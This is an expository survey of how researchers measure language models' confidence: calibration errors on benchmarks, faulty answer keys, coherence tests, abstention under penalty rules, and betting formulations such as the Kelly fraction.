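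A newer comparison, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026), tested 15 models and one volunteer on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered physical reasoning, exact arithmetic, the precise wording of well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question.

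| | Hit rate | Brier score | Brier score with the same confidence every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |

The last column shows what each would have scored by reporting its overall hit rate as its confidence in every answer. For the volunteer, that is 0.705 × 0.295 = 0.208. Varying the confidence from question to question improved the volunteer's score by 0.103 and Gemini's by 0.040. Gemini matched the volunteer mainly by getting more answers right. One person can't represent people in general, but the example shows why equal Brier scores don't imply equal self-knowledge.

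### Figures from 2026

The most widely quoted figures come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions. Scale AI, a company that helps run it, asks each model for its confidence and publishes a calibration error alongside the hit rate. This error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and hit rate, which gives large gaps extra weight and is never smaller than the expected calibration error. The table below shows Scale AI's results of 18 February 2026, as reproduced in a copy of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column shows the error a model with the same hit rate would have if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

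| Model | Hit rate | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |

Gemini's calibration error is far lower than Llama's almost entirely because its hit rate is higher. Its calibration was only slightly better than that of a model claiming certainty every time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro did moderate their stated confidence. Mean overconfidence (mean confidence minus hit rate) can't exceed the calibration error, so Opus's mean confidence was at most 34 + 46 = 80%.

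Later figures come from smaller tests and vary widely. In May 2026, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured models' calibration as they filled gaps in proofs. In September, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that look up evidence before answering. In August, for *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra predict whether it could settle open mathematical conjectures, and the model worked on them until 1 September.

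| Date | Model | Task | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Gaps in proofs | 0.12 |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 | Gaps in proofs | 0.12 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gaps in proofs | 0.13 |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions with evidence | 0.16 |
| August to September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 0.51 |

The 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol covers only the answers it gave at least 90% confidence, but that was almost all of them.

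These figures don't show steady progress or decline, because nobody has put the same questions to successive models under the same conditions. ConfidenceBench comes closest, and its results are mixed. Within each family, larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always reported 25% confidence would have scored 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

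### Answers bunched near certainty

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* lists 123 answers to which GPT-5.6 Sol gave 90% to 100% confidence. Its mean confidence was 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right and 21 were wrong. This gap of about 16 percentage points between confidence and accuracy would lead to heavy losses in a bet with a high penalty for wrong answers.

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so the break-even threshold is 90%. A model that believes it has a 98.5% chance of being right expects to gain 0.985 − 0.015 × 9 = 0.85 points per answer, so it would accept the bet every time. If its actual hit rate is 82.9%, it loses an average of 0.171 × 9 − 0.829 = 0.71 points per answer.

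Lowering every stated confidence by 16 points would fix the average but wouldn't show which 21 answers were wrong. When nearly every answer gets between 97% and 100%, telling right answers from wrong ones depends on differences of a point or two, which may only reflect a habit of writing certain round numbers. A calibration chart with ten bins then has only one useful point. In the same paper, Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more, so this bunching isn't inevitable in a recent model.

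A single summary figure can also hide the range where the confidence is useful. On the proof task, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an overall calibration error of 0.12. For answers given with the highest confidence, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 but 0.12 for Gemini. A user who acts only on those answers would do much better with GPT-5.2. A report should therefore show how many answers fell in each range of confidence and how many of those were right.

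### The choice of questions

A model's calibration depends on the set of questions used to measure it. In an extreme example from Matta and colleagues, a model is perfectly calibrated on a large set of questions, and then only the questions it got wrong are kept. Its confidence in those answers hasn't changed, but its hit rate is now zero, so it looks badly overconfident. Test designers produce a milder version of this effect whenever they discard questions that are easy for current models.

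Claude Opus 4.6 shows how large the effect can be. On HLE in February 2026, it had a calibration error of 46% with a hit rate of 34%, which points to heavy overconfidence. But in *ConfidenceBench*, it was underconfident in all four categories. Even on questions whose answers nobody could know, it tended to default to 25% confidence, although its guesses were right more often than that. Neither result describes the model's calibration in general, so a company using it for tax questions could not rely on either.

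Khaitan and colleagues let the model choose the questions, asking GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed problems that had already been solved or had no clear meaning, which left 87. The model's estimates implied about 54 solutions, but it produced nine.

| Stated chance | Problems | Mean estimate | Solved |
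|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60% to 69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70% to 79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80% to 89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% to 99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The request may have caused part of the overconfidence. A model that knew of only ten promising conjectures could not supply 100 without inflating its estimates for the other 90. Khaitan and colleagues note that they have no evidence about estimates below 50%. They also didn't fix the amount of work per problem in advance, so it isn't clear exactly what event the probabilities referred to. These faults may explain some of the gap between 62% and 10%, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

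The model's stated confidence was better for ranking the problems than for predicting how often it would solve them. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with the highest-rated problems. But the AUROC is imprecise because the model solved only nine problems, and its rough 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is larger, because five of the nine solutions came from two groups of linked problems.

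### Faulty answer keys

A calibration study compares a model's confidence with its recorded success, and the record may be wrong. For example, a program can fix the fault in a piece of software and still fail tests that check for something the task never asked for. The model's justified confidence then counts as overconfidence.

Suppose a model attempts 500 tasks with a mean confidence of 80% and solves 400 of them, so it isn't overconfident. If the tests reject 50 of its correct solutions, the recorded hit rate is 350 / 500 = 70%, and the model appears overconfident by 10 percentage points. In general, if the true hit rate is h and the tests reject a share f of the correct solutions, apparent overconfidence rises by h × f, which here is 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10.

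Discrimination suffers too. Say the true AUROC is 0.80 and the tests reject correct solutions regardless of the model's confidence. The 150 recorded failures now consist of 100 real failures and 50 correct solutions. A recorded success outranks a real failure 80% of the time but a rejected correct solution only half the time, so the recorded AUROC is

(100/150) × 0.80 + (50/150) × 0.50 = 0.70.

| | True | Recorded |
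|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 70% |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 10 points |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Errors on this scale exist in SWE-bench Verified, the test Barkan and colleagues used for their long tasks. In 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 (16%), had tests that reject correct solutions. If a model had solved all 82 and the tests had rejected every solution, its recorded hit rate would be 16 percentage points too low.

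So these 82 tasks could account for at most 16 points of a model's apparent overconfidence, and probably less, because no model is likely to have solved them all. The total effect could be larger if the tasks that OpenAI didn't audit have similar faults. The rise in the Sonnet models' confidence during a task is still evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated model's mean confidence should stay flat whatever the true hit rate is, and the answer key doesn't affect how confidence changes. But the faulty key does make it unclear how far the early and late estimates were from the truth.

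Switching to another test may not help. OpenAI encouraged people to move to the newer SWE-Bench Pro, but its *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes later having to search that test for faulty tasks too. For HLE, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's creators partly replicated this, according to HLE's Wikipedia article. If a model truly got half of these questions right and the errors in the answer key were spread evenly, its recorded hit rate would be about 35%. This would add 15 points of false overconfidence, which would still leave most of a 50-point error unexplained.

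An answer key can also be too lenient. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra "solved" two of the conjectures in Khaitan and colleagues' study only because the researchers had left out conditions when they wrote the problems down. The AUROC on the 92 problems that were open at the start is 0.660 if these two count as successes and 0.718 if they count as failures. When successes are this rare, a couple of doubtful labels can change the result more than most differences between models. An expert should check at least the answers where the model was very sure and the key disagreed, since these contribute most to the calibration error and are the most likely to reveal mistakes in the key. The expert should also check some of the confident answers marked right, because otherwise the corrections will all favour the model.

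### Why calibration isn't enough

A model can match its hit rate perfectly by reporting its overall hit rate as its confidence in every answer, as model A did in the opening section. Matta and colleagues also object that calibrated numbers may contradict one another. If they do, no single set of beliefs could have produced them, and it makes little sense to treat them as probabilities in an expected-utility calculation.

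Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question in three separate conversations, and the model names a different year each time with 95% confidence. At most one of the years is right, so the probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 285%. Someone could sell the model three tickets for 95 cents each, one for each year, that pay $1 if that year is right. If the model acts on its stated confidence, it pays $2.85 and gets back at most $1, so it loses at least $1.85. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

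In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related events in stock returns. They measured how incoherent the answers were by calculating the largest profit that betting against them could guarantee. This calculation doesn't use the actual outcomes, so a faulty answer key can't affect it. They found substantial incoherence, and adding irrelevant details to the question could increase it tenfold.

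Matta and colleagues checked whether the Qwen model's confidence in different answers to the same question added up to 100%. The totals for stated confidence differed from 100% by an average of 506 percentage points. The model gave many different answers to the same factual question and reported near-certainty in each, so its stated confidence did not reflect the uncertainty shown by its varying answers.

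They also tested whether the model was more confident about a harder question than about an easier one contained in it. For example, a two-step question might ask for the birthplace of a film's director, while the easier version names the director and asks only for the birthplace. When confidence was measured by agreement among 16 samples, the model was more confident about the two-step question in 31% of cases. With stated confidence, the figure was only 4.9%, because a model that reports nearly 100% for both questions has little room to rate the harder one higher.

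The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. A model might be 90% sure, wrongly, that Smith directed the film, and be able to name Smith's birthplace. It would then have good reason to be confident about the two-step question. When the easier version names Jones as the director, the model's confidence drops because it has no information about Jones. Its beliefs are mistaken but consistent. Chance also matters, since shares based on 16 samples can easily differ by 10 points or more when the underlying probabilities are equal. The failure to add up to 100% is much harder to explain without incoherence.

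*Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou), a later version of the work, turns these checks into a test called CoherenceBench and uses them for training. The training penalises a model when its confidence levels would let someone make a Dutch book against it. This improved coherence more than training with the Brier score did, including on material unlike the training data, but coherence is what the method was designed to improve. A model that puts 95% on a wrong answer and divides the other 5% among the alternatives is still coherent, so coherence training can't replace a check against the facts.

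## Measuring confidence by letting the model pass

Researchers test whether a model acts on the confidence it reports by letting it pass on questions and recording when it does. The model may answer the question, decline it or, in some versions, hand it to someone else, and the researcher varies the penalty for a wrong answer. Later sections cover contracts for whole tasks and bets against market odds, which are variations on this design.

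If a right answer gains 1 point and a pass scores 0, the break-even threshold depends only on the penalty.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

At a penalty of 10, one mistake cancels ten right answers, so a risk-neutral model should answer only if its estimated chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%. At a penalty of 100, the threshold rises to about 99%.

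Asking the same question at several penalties narrows down the belief the model is acting on. A risk-neutral model that answers at a penalty of 3 and passes at 10 must put its chance of being right between 75% and 91%. If it weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the same choices imply a belief between 86% and 95%. The design can't distinguish these cases, but it allows a consistency check in both. A model that passes at a penalty of 3 should not answer the same question at a penalty of 10 unless its belief has changed.

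### Confidence targets

A model that is told only the penalty for a wrong answer has to work out for itself how confident it should be before answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes stating this threshold in test questions, along with the scoring rule. The model is instructed to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. The penalty is therefore 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%. The paper also lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.

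A model that answers and passes correctly at every target has what the paper calls behavioural calibration. Its decisions show whether it can distinguish an answer with a 60% chance of being right from one with a 95% chance, so it never needs to state a probability.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested confidence targets on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and offered a reward equal to the target, t, for passing, which gives the same threshold as the penalty. The models passed more often as the target rose, but not often enough, and at targets of 75% and 90% all four scored less than they would have by passing on every question.

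The researchers also had each model answer twice and pass if its two answers disagreed. This raised the scores of all four models at every target above zero, so disagreement was a useful sign of doubt that the models didn't fully use in their ordinary decisions about whether to pass.

### RiskEval

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues published RiskEval, a test that gives the model the payoffs but not the threshold. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The questions came from HLE, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). In the prompt, they described the model as a careful test-taker, stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "ABSTAIN", and asked for its best answer and a numerical confidence. They didn't tell the model to maximise its score.

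The researchers then compared each decision with the one that the model's stated confidence c implied. For a penalty λ, the rule is to answer if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model's decision matches this rule. Regret measures how costly the mismatches are:

regret = (1 + λ) × |c − λ/(1 + λ)| if the decision breaks the rule, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model states 70% confidence and answers when the penalty is 10. The threshold is 90.9%, so its regret is 11 × 0.209 = 2.3 points. This equals its expected loss at the stated confidence, since 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. Dividing the regret by 1 + λ, which is 11 here, gives the normalised regret of 0.209, the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold.

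As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models kept answering almost every question. Their stated confidence hardly changed, as it should, because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. The table shows three models' results on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, and a model that always passed would score 0.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-nano | Qwen3-Next-Thinking |
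|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 89% | 51% | 94% |
| Policy consistency | 40% | 19% | 49% |
| Normalised regret | 0.084 | 0.368 | 0.025 |
| Score with the model's own decisions | −0.517 | −0.688 | −0.790 |
| Score with the rule applied by a program | −0.169 | −0.004 | −0.369 |

GPT-5-nano reported about 51% confidence on average, yet it kept answering when it needed at least 91% confidence to justify doing so. A program that answered only when the model's stated confidence met the required threshold removed nearly all of the model's losses, mainly by passing on almost every question.

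Qwen3-Next-Thinking had very little regret but still lost the most points of the three models. Its decisions broke the rule about half the time, but in those cases its stated confidence was only about 5 percentage points from the threshold on average. Policy consistency and regret are informative only alongside the hit rate, because they compare a model's decisions with its own stated confidence. At a penalty of 10, a model that answers every question with 99% confidence and is always wrong gets a perfect result on both.

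The rule also helped little on easier questions. On GPQA Diamond at high penalties, it brought three of the ten models slightly above zero, with a best score of 0.007. On GSM8K, it lowered GPT-5-nano's average score across all penalties from 0.434 to 0.425. That model solved nearly all the problems but reported only 81% confidence on average, so the program passed on many correct answers.

Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, but it had almost no effect. They conclude that models have a strong tendency to answer, which simple changes to the prompt can't easily override. However, they tested only two prompts, and both asked for the model's "best answer", which may have discouraged passing.

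If the models were risk-neutral, their choices imply that they were over 99% sure of nearly every answer, including answers they said they were 50% sure of. More likely, the penalty didn't affect their decisions. In that case, we can't infer their operative beliefs from their choices, because they would have answered whatever they believed.

### When a blind guess pays

Multiple-choice questions allow a stricter test because they set a minimum for how confident a model should be in its favourite option. With four options, that minimum is 25%, the chance that a blind guess is right. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) uses two payoff settings with thresholds well above 25% and two with thresholds below it.

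| Right / wrong | Break-even threshold | Average points from a blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| +1 / −8 | 89% | −5.75 |
| +1 / −4 | 80% | −2.75 |
| +4 / −1 | 20% | +0.25 |
| +8 / −1 | 11% | +1.25 |

In the last two settings, even a model that knows nothing about the question should answer. The prompt told the models to score as high as possible, so every pass in those settings was a mistake, whatever the model believed.

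On GPQA, the six models, all from 2024, sometimes passed when a blind guess would have gained points on average, and even when there was no penalty for a wrong answer. They also answered when they should have passed. When a right answer earned no points and a wrong one lost a point, so that answering could only lower their score, they passed on only 6% to 42% of questions.

Wu and colleagues then removed the questions and offered the same payoffs for a blind choice among four options, such as boxes or doors. With nothing to gain from guessing, the models passed 93% to 99% of the time. They could reason about the payoffs when that was the only task, but mostly failed to do so while also answering a question.

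This suggested splitting the task into three separate requests. The model first answered the question, then estimated its confidence, and finally decided whether to submit the answer. These are the average scores on GPQA, where 1 is the maximum and passing every time scores 0:

| Prompt | +1 / −8 | +1 / −4 | +4 / −1 | +8 / −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs not mentioned | −3.66 | −1.59 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
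| Payoffs stated | −3.47 | −1.52 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Three separate requests | −1.31 | −0.94 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Stating the payoffs in one prompt barely helped. Splitting the three steps into separate requests removed more than half of the loss at the highest penalty, but the models still scored lower than if they had always passed. When guessing was worthwhile, separate requests slightly lowered scores. Listing the three steps within one prompt gave no consistent improvement.

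Two sample replies show how a pass can look like caution. In both, the model was 95% sure of its answer, and it would gain 1 point if right and lose 8 if wrong. In one reply, it calculated an expected score of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and chose to answer. In the other, it declined because the possible loss outweighed the possible gain. Declining would be right for an agent that weighed a lost point more than 2.4 times as heavily as a won one, but the reply mentioned no such weighting. The model may have skipped the calculation and passed because the penalty was large.

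### Handing the question to a teammate

A model can also reveal doubt by letting someone else answer. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted the Delegate Game from research on animals. The model either answers a question or delegates it to a teammate, and its goal is for the team to get as many right answers as possible. Before playing, it sees how often the teammate answered similar questions correctly.

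The teammate's hit rate replaces the break-even threshold. If the teammate is right 70% of the time, the model should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 70%. Both choices end in either a right or a wrong answer, so a risk-averse model has no safe option to prefer. The model also doesn't report a confidence level, so it can't succeed by repeating the sort of number people write when they sound sure.

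Ackerman first had each model answer all the questions without a teammate. A model that uses its own confidence should later keep the questions it answered correctly and delegate the ones it got wrong. But a model could produce much the same pattern just by delegating questions that look hard, such as long ones full of symbols.

To control for this, Ackerman recorded each question's subject, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, as well as human difficulty ratings for GPQA and answer type for SimpleQA. For models that reveal token probabilities, he also asked them what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer. He then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely the decision to answer follows earlier success after accounting for these cues. A value of 0 means no remaining link, and 1 means a perfect one.

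Many of the 17 models showed a significant link between their decisions and correctness, but the highest value on any of the four question sets was 0.3, and few models showed a link on all four. Newer models tended to do better. Correctness is only a rough measure of confidence, so Ackerman also compared the decisions with how widely the model had spread its token probabilities over the answer options. The highest value for this comparison was almost 0.5.

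The controls can't rule out every cue. For instance, a model may have learned that questions about obscure people are hard for everyone, and the listed variables would capture this only in part. The low correlations also don't prove that a model lacks a sense of its own confidence. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some were reluctant to delegate even to one with a perfect record. Ackerman suspects that their training discourages delegating.

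### From confidence to passing

In a 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues tried to trace how confidence leads to a decision. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice and used them in four phases.

| Phase | What the model does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses one of four options | Confidence before passing is possible |
| 2 | Chooses an option or passes | The threshold the model applies by itself |
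| 3 | As in phase 2, with its internal activity altered | Whether changing confidence changes passing |
| 4 | Answers only above a stated confidence | Whether the model follows a given threshold |

Measuring the model's confidence before offering a pass is a useful precaution, because once the model can pass, its probabilities for the four answers may already reflect its decision to pass.

The main results are for GPT-4o. In phase 1, without a pass option, it got 63.7% of the questions right. The phase 2 prompt said it was "better to be safe than sorry" and falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option. GPT-4o passed on 56.6% of the questions in this phase. Its phase 1 confidence, taken from its token probabilities after temperature scaling, predicted these passes far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text.

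Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or pass when its confidence was 77%. The shift from passing to answering was gradual. On their fitted curve, the model still passed about 27% of the time at 97% confidence and answered about 27% of the time at 57%. This phase had no payoffs, so the 77% threshold reflects the cautious prompt as well as any caution of the model's own.

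Passing improved accuracy only slightly. GPT-4o was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, 5.4 percentage points more than when it had to answer everything. If the pass option didn't change its other answers, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it passed on. So even a model that uses its confidence to decide when to pass can skip many questions it would have answered correctly.

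### Steering the model's confidence

In phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects passing, rather than only correlating with it, by changing the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They averaged its activity over 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over passing, then subtracted its average activity over 25 where it favoured an answer only weakly. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less so.

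Gemma passed on 28.2% of questions without intervention. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from passing to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

The experiment shows that something inside the model controls whether it answers, but it is less clear that this is the model's belief that its answer is right. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of passing, so the difference between the sets partly represents the tendency to pass. Their measure of shifted confidence also includes the change in the probability of passing, which is very close to the outcome the measure is meant to explain. A difference taken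 from phase 1, when the model couldn't pass, would be better evidence that belief controls the decision. The researchers used phase 2 because they wanted to alter confidence in the setting where the model uses it.

### Following an instructed threshold

In phase 4, the researchers told the models to judge their confidence silently, answer if it was above a given threshold and otherwise pass. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. GPT-4o passed more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from phase 1 still helped predict which questions it would answer.

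It didn't follow the threshold exactly. In the fitted model, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer and pass when

instructed threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. Solving for confidence shows how sure GPT-4o had to be at each threshold:

| Instructed threshold | Confidence at which GPT-4o answered half the time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 99% |

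At every level in the table, the model was more cautious than the instruction required. Moon notes that it passed on 47% of the questions at the 10% threshold. Its top choice among four options should have at least a 25% chance of being right, so it had no reason to pass on any question at that threshold.

Stated confidence also predicted passing. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, it helped predict passing beyond what the token probabilities could, in both phases where the model was free to pass and was not steered. It was worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The confidence that models state can therefore be connected to their decisions, even though RiskEval found almost no sign of this.

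### Why one study finds rigidity and the other control

The models tested in RiskEval barely reacted to penalties a thousand times larger, while GPT-4o passed more often each time the threshold rose. The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Wang and colleagues | Kumaran and colleagues, phase 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Model must derive it from the payoffs | Stated as a percentage |
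| Questions | Exam and mathematics questions, some with free-text answers | Factual questions with four options |
| Reply | Best answer and a confidence level | One digit, with 5 meaning pass |
| Models | Ten, not including GPT-4o | GPT-4o and three others |

The obvious explanation is that models can follow a threshold but don't work one out from a penalty. Wu and colleagues' results fit this, since the models they tested did better when the decision was a separate step. Kalai and colleagues' results also fit, since they gave four frontier models a stated target and the models responded to it.

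Moon's experiments show that stating the threshold isn't enough for small open models. He tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. He first used Kalai and colleagues' wording, then changed it while keeping the threshold at 75%.

| Wording | Mean share of questions passed |
|---|---|
| Threshold stated outright | 20% |
| The same rule as point penalties | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
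| Permission to pass, with no threshold | 55% |
| Threshold, plus a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

Replacing the threshold with penalties had little effect, but the line about the form of the reply had a very large one. Even with that line, the models didn't respond to the threshold itself. The rule requires more passing at a higher threshold, but when Moon raised it from 50% to 90%, passing fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. On 40% of the questions, one version of a model made decisions that no fixed belief could justify, such as passing at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

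Moon also tested models without requiring them to estimate their confidence. He showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, and asked whether to submit or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.46. But when it had to decide about its own answers without being given a probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased how often it abstained by only 3.4 points.

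The way Kumaran and colleagues selected models and prompts narrows the gap further. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it passed on only 4% of questions in phase 2. Gemma, given GPT-4o's prompt in phase 4, passed on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma pass every time at a threshold of 100%. This was reasonable for studying how passing works once it occurs, but two of their five models had at first been about as rigid as those in RiskEval.

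Gemma's case is also evidence that a prompt can overcome the habit of answering, as is that of GPT-5-mini, which hardly ever passed in RiskEval. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini 1 point for a right answer, took away 1 for a wrong one and gave 0.4 for passing, so answering scored better on average only if its chance of being right was above 70%. They also asked for its confidence and added principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, GPT-5-mini passed 44% of the time, compared with 3% when it was simply told to answer.

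Zong and colleagues found that the reward for passing had the strongest effect on whether models answered. A larger penalty for wrong answers can set the same threshold as a reward of 0.4 for passing, but the reward presents passing as something worth doing. Even with this reward, GPT-5-mini didn't pass often enough. It was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered, which works out to about 0.34 points per question overall, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by always passing.

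So the outright threshold is probably only part of the explanation. The wording of the option strongly affects how often a model passes, but whether it responds to the size of the threshold seems to depend more on the model. GPT-4o and the frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues responded, and Moon's small models didn't. Giving the same models both kinds of rule, with the same questions and the same wording for a pass, would test this directly. Moon's design comes close, but his models were far smaller than those in the other studies.

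A high passing rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following a threshold, and a model that rarely passes may still have useful information about how likely its answers are to be right. To measure confidence this way, researchers have to vary the threshold and check that the model passes more often as it rises, and that it passes on the questions it would have got wrong.

### Newer models and training

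Research on the models of late 2026 doesn't yet settle whether they pass more often when the confidence threshold for answering is higher. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave eight models, including several Claude models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6-Luna, a confidence target of 90% on problems that were sometimes impossible to solve. It used only one target, so it can't show how passing changes with the threshold. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) varied the penalty, but on questions with the correct option removed. A right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 0.5, 1 or 2, so the thresholds were only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that didn't notice the missing option could have good reason to guess, so the design is better suited to studying whether models spot a faulty question than how sure they are of an answer.

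Training might make a model follow thresholds reliably where prompts don't. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, to answer or pass at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%. A version trained on four thresholds answered more often at lower thresholds, as it should: 64% of the questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding a request to keep the reply to a few words made it answer 93%, so what it had learned still depended on the prompt.

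*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) claims the first successful training of a single model to follow different targets. Its goal differs slightly from the break-even rule, because the share of correct answers among all those the model gives must be at least the target. Suppose the target is 75% and a model is certain of ten answers and 50% sure of ten others. If it gives all twenty, 15 should be right on average, which meets the target. Under the break-even rule it should pass on the ten doubtful ones, because with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, each would lose a point on average. A model could therefore meet its targets without its passes revealing how sure it was of any particular answer.

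## Measuring confidence by bets and odds

A model that can only answer or pass compares its confidence with one threshold at a time. When it bets against a price, it can also choose a side and a stake. Prediction markets let people bet this way on future events. Usually, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes, a Yes share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents implies a probability of 50%. A trader who thinks the event is more likely than that should buy Yes, and one who thinks it is less likely should buy No.

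The side a bettor takes shows whether their belief is above or below the price. The size of the bet may also show how far the belief is from the price, but only if we know the bettor's attitude to risk.

### The optimal bet

Suppose an agent with linear utility, which values every dollar equally, has $100 and believes the chance of Yes is 70%. It can bet on either side at a price of 50%, so each dollar staked returns $2 if the bet wins. A dollar staked on Yes returns 0.7 × 2 = $1.40 on average and a dollar staked on No returns $0.60, so the agent should stake all $100 on Yes, despite a 30% chance of losing everything. It would do the same with a belief of 51%, and with a belief of 49% it would stake everything on No. Because the agent stakes the full $100 in each case, the size of its bet gives no information about its belief beyond which side it chose.

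An agent with logarithmic utility is more careful, because losing its last dollar would be infinitely bad. Let p be its belief, q the price and f the fraction of its money that it stakes on Yes. Winning multiplies its money by 1 + f(1 − q)/q and losing multiplies it by 1 − f, so it maximises

p × ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

p(1 − q) / (q + f(1 − q)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f), which simplifies to f = (p − q) / (1 − q).

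This is the Kelly fraction, from a 1956 paper by J. L. Kelly. Staking this fraction of wealth on every bet maximises wealth's expected growth rate. In the example it is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, so the agent stakes $40. If the agent's belief is below the price, it stakes the fraction (q − p)/q on No instead.

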